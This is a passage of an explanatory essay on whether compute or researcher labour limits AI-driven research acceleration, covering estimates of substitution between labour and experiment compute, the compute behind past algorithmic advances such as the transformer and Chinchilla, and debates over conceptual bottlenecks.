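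The disagreement survived most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran.

| Check | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

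If researchers become more productive, companies may both pay them more and give them more compute, although neither change caused the other. The last check therefore uses wages for skilled work in the surrounding area, which should not have this problem.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in all these cases, but the 0.89 deserves more attention than they give it. Because it is below 1, it implies a ceiling, at roughly 300 times today's pace if α is 0.5. A different way of calculating chip costs was enough to change the result from strong substitutes to weak complements.

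The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem. Experiment compute in this data set is calculated as a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The regression then uses training compute to explain a ratio whose numerator is also based on training compute, so it is bound to fit well and leaves little for prices to explain. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of experiment to training compute has changed over the years.

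Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. So there is good reason to doubt both estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

### What share of compute goes to experiments

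The one-third ratio looks odd beside later estimates. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models. The other 90 per cent was experiment compute in the broad sense of any training that did not directly shape a model the public could use. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models, are similar.

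OpenAI may have used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final runs, while Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much, a 27-fold difference. The most likely explanation is that the "training" budget in the news report included many runs that never led to a product. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor every year, the error would change only the constant term and not the estimates of σ. The estimates would be affected if the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024, but nobody outside the companies has the figures for all those years to check.

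The 90 per cent figure shows that AI companies value experiments highly, but it doesn't determine σ. A company might run a lot of experiments because compute is a cheap replacement for researchers, or because its researchers can't make progress without experiments. A record of spending over time would be more useful, because if experiments are getting cheaper, the share of the research budget spent on them should fall if σ is below 1 and rise if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish such figures.

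AI agents make labour (L) harder to separate from experiment compute (K) because they need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can now use the same chip to run either agents or experiments, so adding labour this way leaves less compute for experiments.

### Why sceptics expect compute to set the limit

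The sceptics argue that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to test each new method, and every test uses compute. Better planning saves some of that compute, but once a company is running the best experiments it can think of, even a million extra researchers could only wait for the results. The sceptics add that as the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more experiments, so progress on a fixed supply of chips would eventually slow down.

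Tom Davidson sets out this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to answer it. He also gives a numerical version from Epoch AI. Economists have estimated that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. If AI research is similar, no amount of labour could make it six times faster on today's compute. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply maximum speeds from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

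### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide for several reasons. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

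Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms at first can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but later invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. It might take longer, since somebody has to find out which new ways of working are effective, and in AI research this may itself require experiments.

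In principle there is no ceiling, because a company with unlimited AI workers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and simulate an experiment without using its experiment chips. Davidson admits that this is hopelessly impractical. The argument shows only that the formula must fail at some extreme, and a company might hit a practical ceiling long before then.

His more practical argument is that K can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. If researchers find a way to train a given model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The sceptic can answer that the bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If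 the sceptic were right, progress in methods should have slowed over that period, but it did not.

That is a strong argument against a σ near zero but a much weaker one against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have made up for a moderate loss of experiments. The argument also assumes that gains found in small runs carry over to large ones, which is not true of every method.

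Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited, brilliant labour would speed up progress by less than tenfold, and he doubts even a ceiling of thirtyfold. Such a workforce could run smaller tests, stop failing runs early and remove waste from every layer of the software. It could also work on improvements that need no large training run, such as scaffolding, the software that lets a finished model use tools and plan its work. Davidson thinks only one of these routes has to avoid the compute bottleneck for progress to exceed those ceilings.

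This is a judgement about what clever people could do, and people in the field disagree. Forethought reports that researchers interviewed about a 900-fold increase in thinking guessed it might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. With α = 0.5, the formula gives those speeds when σ is between 0.5 and about 0.93. These values are all below 1, and the lower ones imply ceilings that Davidson rejects.

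Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He concludes that compute would not hold back an AI-driven acceleration much in its early stages. But according to the table of paces, a thousand times the labour would make progress 32 times faster if ρ is 0 and only 10 times faster if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware.

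### A company of slow thinkers

If an AI company had all of today's chips but its researchers thought ten times more slowly than today's do, most people would expect it to fall far behind. This suggests that faster thinking should help a great deal, unless human researchers happen to think at just the speed beyond which thinking faster stops helping.

Greenblatt and Lifland develop this idea in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) by comparing three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute.

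| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work in | One-fiftieth of NormalCorp's | Normal | 50 times NormalCorp's |
| Number of researchers | One-fifth of NormalCorp's | Normal | 50 times NormalCorp's |
| Quality of researchers | Nobody above NormalCorp's median | A normal mix | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is an imaginary company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's results in at most a tenth of its own allotted time. He argues that AutomatedCorp should therefore be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

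Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can accept that cutting labour would slow progress a lot, yet deny that adding labour would speed it up as much. With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.71 again, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress about four times slower, but raising it tenfold makes progress only 2.4 times faster. When labour and compute are complements and a company has them in balance, a cut in labour slows progress by a larger factor than a proportional increase speeds it up.

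Compute and labour may be in balance today because companies spend more on whichever they are short of, but Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes much difference. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. If neither input held back the other only within a narrow range, the field should have left that range long ago. Companies also can't pay their staff to think 50 times faster, so they can't adjust that part of their labour. Imaginary aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also argue that their compute and labour were in balance, and conclude that thinking at human speed would gain them little.

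One good objection from a reader of the piece is that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100 chips per researcher and no idea what to do with them. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, and the field had years to adapt as that ratio changed. If researchers had always been scarce, they would have automated more of their work and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower in that world, but by less than we intuitively expect, so the argument from symmetry would imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

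Another reader doubted that so many researchers could usefully work in parallel, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a harsh penalty for this duplication, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to working about five times faster. Each of AutomatedCorp's researchers would still be 50 times faster individually.

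The thought experiment strongly suggests that more thinking would speed up research even with today's chips. It can't establish that the speed-up would be twentyfold, because that figure depends on a guess about SlowCorp, and nobody has ever seen a company like it.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose more direct ways to find out. An AI company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, so the company could use AI agents instead of people. A survey would be even cheaper. It could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

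The survey would probably not settle much. With α = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41 per cent if σ is 1 and by 38 per cent if σ is 0.71. Managers can't tell those apart, and a randomised trial would need a great many teams to detect the difference. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second. An experiment can't vary human labour that widely, so AI agents may be more than a mere substitute for human researchers in such a study. The experimenters would also have to work with target models of several sizes, because nobody knows how much the need for experiment compute grows with model size.

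In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all of this as data they wanted. Theorists have mostly worked around the missing data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the limits imposed by experiment compute to later research.

A few recent tests of AI agents come close to showing how well research labour can substitute for compute. *MLS-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve the training of language models. Normally each agent could do three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a variant, it could use the compute from the first two runs for experiments of any number and size. The agents generally did worse in the variant, even though they could have kept to the original plan. Using many small experiments well takes judgement, and these agents, from the spring of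 2026, did not have enough of it. Even a large amount of labour of that quality would be a poor substitute for compute.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated attempts by the same agent with the same underlying model. Attempts that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs (1 would be a perfect match in order). Agents that used less than a quarter of the budget still ran all 40 of the experiments allowed, but chose methods that needed less compute. Experiments that use less compute may be less valuable, but the correlation could also arise because agents whose searches are going well carry on and use more compute.

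The best starting point for measuring σ may be *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. Each researcher, human or AI, gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. A separate AI agent writes and runs the code, so programming skill matters less. Because everyone gets the same compute, the test can show how much more a better researcher achieves with it, but not how much less compute that researcher would need to get the same results as others. Repeating the test with 4 and 400 hours of computing would begin to show that. Even 400 hours is far below the frontier, where the example of 1,000 chips running for two months comes to about 1.4 million chip-hours.

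## How much compute past algorithmic advances needed

TasteVal allows each researcher 40 hours on one H100 chip, which would be about enough to repeat every experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The largest training runs today use millions of times more compute than that. Discovering a method can therefore take far less compute than getting the full benefit from it. If discovery takes little compute, a laboratory with few chips can still find important methods, but it will gain less from them than a competitor with more chips if the benefit grows with the size of the run.

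### What 36 methods cost to discover

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of calculations used to train every model in the original paper, including comparison runs. The last column below converts some of these totals into time on a single H100 running at 30 per cent of its top speed.

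| Innovation | Year | Calculations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into common chunks) | 2015 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 37 hours |
| FlashAttention (the same arithmetic with less memory traffic) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 24 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how large a model to train on how much text) | 2022 | 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 11 years |
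| Multi-token prediction (guessing several words ahead) | 2024 | 3.85 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 41 years |

Nine of the 36 advances used a negligible number of calculations. Among the rest, the number of calculations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the combined speed of the chips they used grew 2.14-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices explain only part of the growth.

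Most of the nine innovations that took little compute to develop are ways of spreading a training run over many chips. They don't change the arithmetic, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check that it still learns, but they do need the chips. PTD-P, for example, was tested on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under either of two strict limits. The first was the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, or two and a half months on one H100. The second was a maximum of 8 H100s. Each limit would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, but not the same half. PTD-P, for example, falls well within the first limit but far exceeds the second.

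The innovations that fall within the GPT-2 limit are also mostly old. All eight from 2024 exceeded it, seven of them by a factor of more than 30. They may not have needed that much compute, because researchers who have more chips tend to use them. If the trend continues, Barnett expects that the typical innovation, excluding those that use negligible compute, will use 10<sup>24</sup> calculations by 2028, about 500 times the GPT-2 limit.

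### What the catalogue misses

Published papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. A team may have tried many other designs first, and Barnett had no way to count those runs. Multiplying every figure in the catalogue by ten gives a rough idea of how much this matters. About 15 of the 36 innovations would still meet the GPT-2 limit, compared with around 20 before. The drop is only moderate because the innovations' compute requirements vary so widely.

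The compute used in full-scale tests is harder to account for. A company that reads about a promising method still has to test whether it works in a model thousands of times larger, and the compute for that test is often reported in a different paper or not at all. Barnett also left out everything after pretraining, as well as closed models, whose developers run some of the largest experiments. On the other hand, researchers under a strict compute limit would have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner, so they might still have developed some of the innovations that exceeded the limit.

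The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, even though half of them could account for almost all of the progress or almost none of it. Barnett suggests measuring each innovation's value in future work.

Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the most valuable advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A reader objected that the three largest advances in Josephson's list, including the transformer, had come from experiments of around 10<sup>19</sup> calculations. Barnett's figure for the transformer broadly supports the reader.

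Some of Josephson's evidence came from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 with and without various methods. The methods they expected to help at every scale did help, while the one they expected to help only at large scale did not. But that method, multi-query attention, mainly saves memory when a trained model generates text, whereas they measured how well the model predicted text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much compute researchers need to discover such methods.

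### The 22,000-fold gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its number of parameters, the amount of training text and the year. In the formula, each parameter and each word of text counts for a constant percentage more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months.

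Compounding this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not see a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. The confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months would give a gain of about 340-fold, and one of 4.5 months would give about 100-million-fold.

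The formula also assumes that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues warned that this was probably wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made the same assumption for lack of data to test it.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by testing single components on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The gains below are compute multipliers.

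| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (the formula inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding (tells the model the order of the words) | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW (a variant of the Adam optimizer) | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |

The whole modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues then took generous estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into chunks. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

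### Why the gains did not multiply

The combined gain of 7.9 is smaller than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains, probably because the parts of a model depend on one another. Suppose a modern model needs 1 unit of compute, or 3 units if either part A or part B alone is swapped for an old version. Multiplying gives 9 units for a model with both old parts, but if those parts were designed to work together, it might need only 4. Each old part does worse in the modern model than in the old one, so testing it there exaggerates the gain from replacing it.

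Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. They haven't tested the explanation directly, but it fits where the shortfall occurred. They built a "retro" transformer by reverting four parts to older versions. Based on the separate tests, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. That difference accounts for nearly all of the gap between 21.7 and 7.9.

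The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction, but the improvement over the LSTM then falls from 7.9 to 5.9.

### An advantage that grows with the run

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor of 290 by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, they plotted the lowest error reached at each level of compute. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimate of that. The remaining error closely followed a power law:

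Error above the minimum = A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute divides the transformer's remaining error by 10<sup>0.093</sup>, or 1.24. An LSTM needs 10<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about 24, times the compute for the same improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute.

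This gain is scale-dependent, meaning the compute multiplier changes with the amount of compute. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the later refinements gave nearly the same gain at every scale.

| Compute used by the transformer | Extra compute an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| About 10<sup>15</sup> calculations | 7.9 times |
| About 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations | 29 times |
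| A typical notable model of 2017 | 77 times |
| A typical notable model of 2023 (1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations) | 352 times |

The last row is for an older transformer trained with an inefficient balance of model size and data, so the best transformers of 2023 had a larger advantage. Other estimates of the transformer's compute multiplier vary a lot. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but they used the same exponents for transformers and LSTMs in their formula. They also cite an earlier measurement of 61 on a translation task.

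The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction makes almost no difference at 10<sup>19</sup> calculations but gives a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 level.

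The estimated total gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold. Because the gains from separate changes multiply, each change's share of the total is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
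| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes together give a factor of about 1,300, or 88 per cent of the total on this scale. The remaining 12 per cent is a factor of 2.6, which still cuts the compute for a training run by more than half. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. That gap could come from better data, methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

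### How far the result rests on extrapolation

The largest LSTM in these experiments had 20.5 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. The 352-fold gain depends on the power laws still holding in runs more than 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a heroic extrapolation and cautions against relying too much on one paper.

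When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the curves fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They did not find it very sensitive to their estimate of the unavoidable error.

The LSTM's exponent could well be wrong. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. In one check, turning off a standard LSTM setting called dropout reduced the error from 6.5 to 5.9, and further tuning might improve the results for large LSTMs even more. The experiments may also have favoured the LSTMs because the models read passages of only 128 word-pieces, and Ho and colleagues point out that transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

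An earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. The share of the two scale-dependent changes has been much steadier. It was close to 90 per cent in that version, and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the earlier results, gives 91 per cent at 2025 compute levels. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a few changes dominated than they are for the size of the total.

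Coming close to 22,000 is also weak confirmation, because that figure may be far off. Companies with more compute may also have better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. Economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be much slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to readers of Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, said that the main findings would matter even if the total were ten times too high or too low.

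### Checks and objections from 2026

Beren thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has nearly the same design as the much weaker Llama 2, but its developers trained it on more text, chosen to suit the tasks people care about. Beren proposed training both old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether design or data made more difference.

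Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind with designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, better data gave a 12-fold gain on a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. All the designs were transformers, so the modest gain from design fits the finding that refinements since the transformer have added little at small scale. The gains again did not multiply. The newest design with the newest data improved on the 2019 combination by about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold.

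The results for data are consistent with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text. Better data can help a model answer exam questions without improving those predictions much. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If so, the benefit of some data improvements shrinks with scale instead of growing.

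Another check comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that the efficiency of such models had improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. The gains were similar at both sizes studied, though slightly larger at 124 million parameters than at 1.5 billion. For 2019 to 2023, the contest's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, compared with the 2.9-fold gain predicted from the experiments on separate components. Gundlach thinks contestants have tuned their methods to the contest, but also that the earlier paper probably missed some innovations.

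At least one discovery made with little compute in the contest has worked at large scale. According to METR (2026), developers of frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 have adopted Muon, an optimizer that contestants used to set records. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale-dependence. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found that the gain grows with compute. One estimated it at 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, and the other at 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. Those estimates disagree, but using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold. Scale-dependent changes would then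 make up about 97 per cent of the total on a log scale.

### Cheap discoveries with expensive benefits

Barnett's catalogue includes the two most valuable algorithmic advances, which took very different amounts of compute to develop. The transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, and the Chinchilla scaling laws took about 2,600 times as many.

Showing that the transformer was better than the LSTM took little compute because its advantage appears at small scale. Even at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations, which an H100 can do in a few seconds, it was nearly eight times as efficient. A small laboratory could have seen this, but not that the advantage would grow to hundreds of times. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the Chinchilla correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until models became very large, and because finding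 it required many large runs.

Once a scale-dependent method exists, growth in compute can look like a steady flow of new ideas. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Gundlach and colleagues calculate, the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs rises about 63 per cent a year even if nobody improves the transformer. In that case, comparing each year's models with an LSTM would show rapid algorithmic progress, even though comparing them with an ordinary transformer of the same size would show none.

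Developers with little compute have therefore gained much less from the same ideas. The changes that gave a 3,360-fold gain at the 2023 level of compute gave only about a 20-fold gain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations. Using the paper's earlier figures, Forethought estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 7 months for developers who kept enlarging their runs, and every 13 months for those who stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> calculations. Most of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch to the transformer.

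Barnett thinks limits on compute alone would not dramatically slow the discovery of new methods, while Gundlach and colleagues think they could substantially slow algorithmic progress. These conclusions seem to conflict, but they may be compatible because Barnett counts the methods researchers could have found under a limit, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute the methods save. A limit could allow most of the discoveries and still prevent much of the savings.

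Neither study measures σ, which describes how well researchers' work can replace experiment compute. σ depends partly on whether researchers can tell from small tests which gains will grow with scale. The reader who replied to Josephson points out that a method doesn't have to work equally well at every size, as long as its improvement follows a predictable trend. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. A laboratory that measures scaling exponents as well as gains could spot an advance like the transformer early, if the trend holds beyond the sizes it has tested.

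Forethought adds that more compute also makes it easier to notice methods whose advantage grows with scale. A well-tuned old method can beat a poor implementation of a better one in a small test, but in a large run the better method may be so far ahead that it wins even when poorly implemented. Larger experiments might also reveal methods that nobody can detect today. If compute stopped growing, researchers would lose this help in finding new methods, and the gains from the methods they already have would stop growing too.

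## Whether missing ideas delay progress whatever the tools

Some advances have to wait until somebody poses the problem differently, and more experiments do little to bring them closer. Physicists in the 1880s believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but when they tried to measure the Earth's motion through it, they detected none. Repeating the measurement would have made them surer of the result, but the explanation came in 1905, when Einstein dropped the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

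AI may face a similar conceptual bottleneck. If large language models lack something that no variation on their design will supply, a company that tests variations a hundred times faster will get a better language model but may come no closer to AGI. People can hold this view and still expect rapid progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI models will be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier to run but won't dramatically change the nature of the models.

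Better tools would make the bottleneck more important, by Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers spend five of the nine years between two paradigms looking for the right idea. If everything else took no time, new paradigms would arrive only 1.8 times as often. Lambert similarly expects good ideas to become more valuable than good execution in software in today's research.

### Architecture, training signal and theory

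A network's architecture determines which of its parts exchange information. An LSTM compresses all the text it has processed into a running summary, and better training text can't remove that limit. Researchers can test a new architecture quickly once they have thought of it, because they can swap it into an existing setup and check whether the error falls.

A network may be able to learn a skill but fail to do so because it lacks a training signal, which is feedback during training that marks one output as better than another. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that the biggest change of the previous year was that reinforcement learning on language models had "finally worked". Given the right feedback, he said, it produced the reliability of a human expert, though he thought researchers had conclusively shown this only for competitive programming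 and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The transformer was already years old, but researchers had lacked a way to reward it for good reasoning.

Without a theory of which architectures and signals work and why, research is slower, but people can still find something that works. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. He contrasts this with mathematics, where inventing group theory mattered more than settling any one conjecture. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that today's AI systems "can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which they can find out without asking a powerful question.

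His reply is convincing for improvements within deep learning but less so for a new paradigm, because the fifteen years he cites began after researchers had found deep learning.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an improvement. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), thinks that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without cheating. Patel lists some measures that would suit any paradigm, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Researchers could use such tests to confirm that a new paradigm works, but the tests would give them little help in finding it if every early attempt scored close to zero, as attempts at general relativity surely would.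 The video game test would guide them better, because a system that learns slightly faster gets a slightly higher score.

### What the main proponents think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

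Yann LeCun's main evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He concludes that language turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard. He grants that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

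The teenager learning to drive has already spent about sixteen years watching things move and collide, so the lessons are only the last part of a long training. But that earlier learning is what LeCun wants machines to do, and it is hard to get from next-word prediction. A language model can assign a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 pieces of text in its vocabulary. Doing the same for images is hard because even a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10<sup>154</sup> possible versions, and most of the differences between them don't matter.

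AMI Labs therefore uses what LeCun calls a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. A JEPA predicts a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. In simplified form, training reduces this error:

Error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖<sup>2</sup>

Here x is the present scene, a is an action, and y is the scene that follows. The encoder E turns each scene into a list of numbers, and the predictor P predicts the second list from the first. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. But an encoder that turned every scene into the same list would have an error of zero and would have learned nothing, so developers have to add a rule that keeps the lists different. JEPA is as much a new training signal as a new architecture, despite its name.

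In a study published on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes the small model as well fed with data, so the result supports better training data as much as it supports a new paradigm. A better picture of the world must also lead to better actions before it can rival language models in programming.

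The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need help from symbols, meaning explicit statements that a computer can store, retrieve and compare. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent and that it needs symbols at 80 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was arguing with him, had put the chances at 60 and 34 per cent. Marcus added that he and LeCun, who often quarrelled, completely agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough.

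Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with a memory for symbolic statements. Part of this has arguably happened, since AI agents now write notes to files, query databases and send their proofs to checking programs. Marcus could reasonably say this vindicates symbolic methods, and his opponents could reply that most of the reasoning still happens in the language model. But if this was a paradigm shift, it happened without a noticeable pause in progress.

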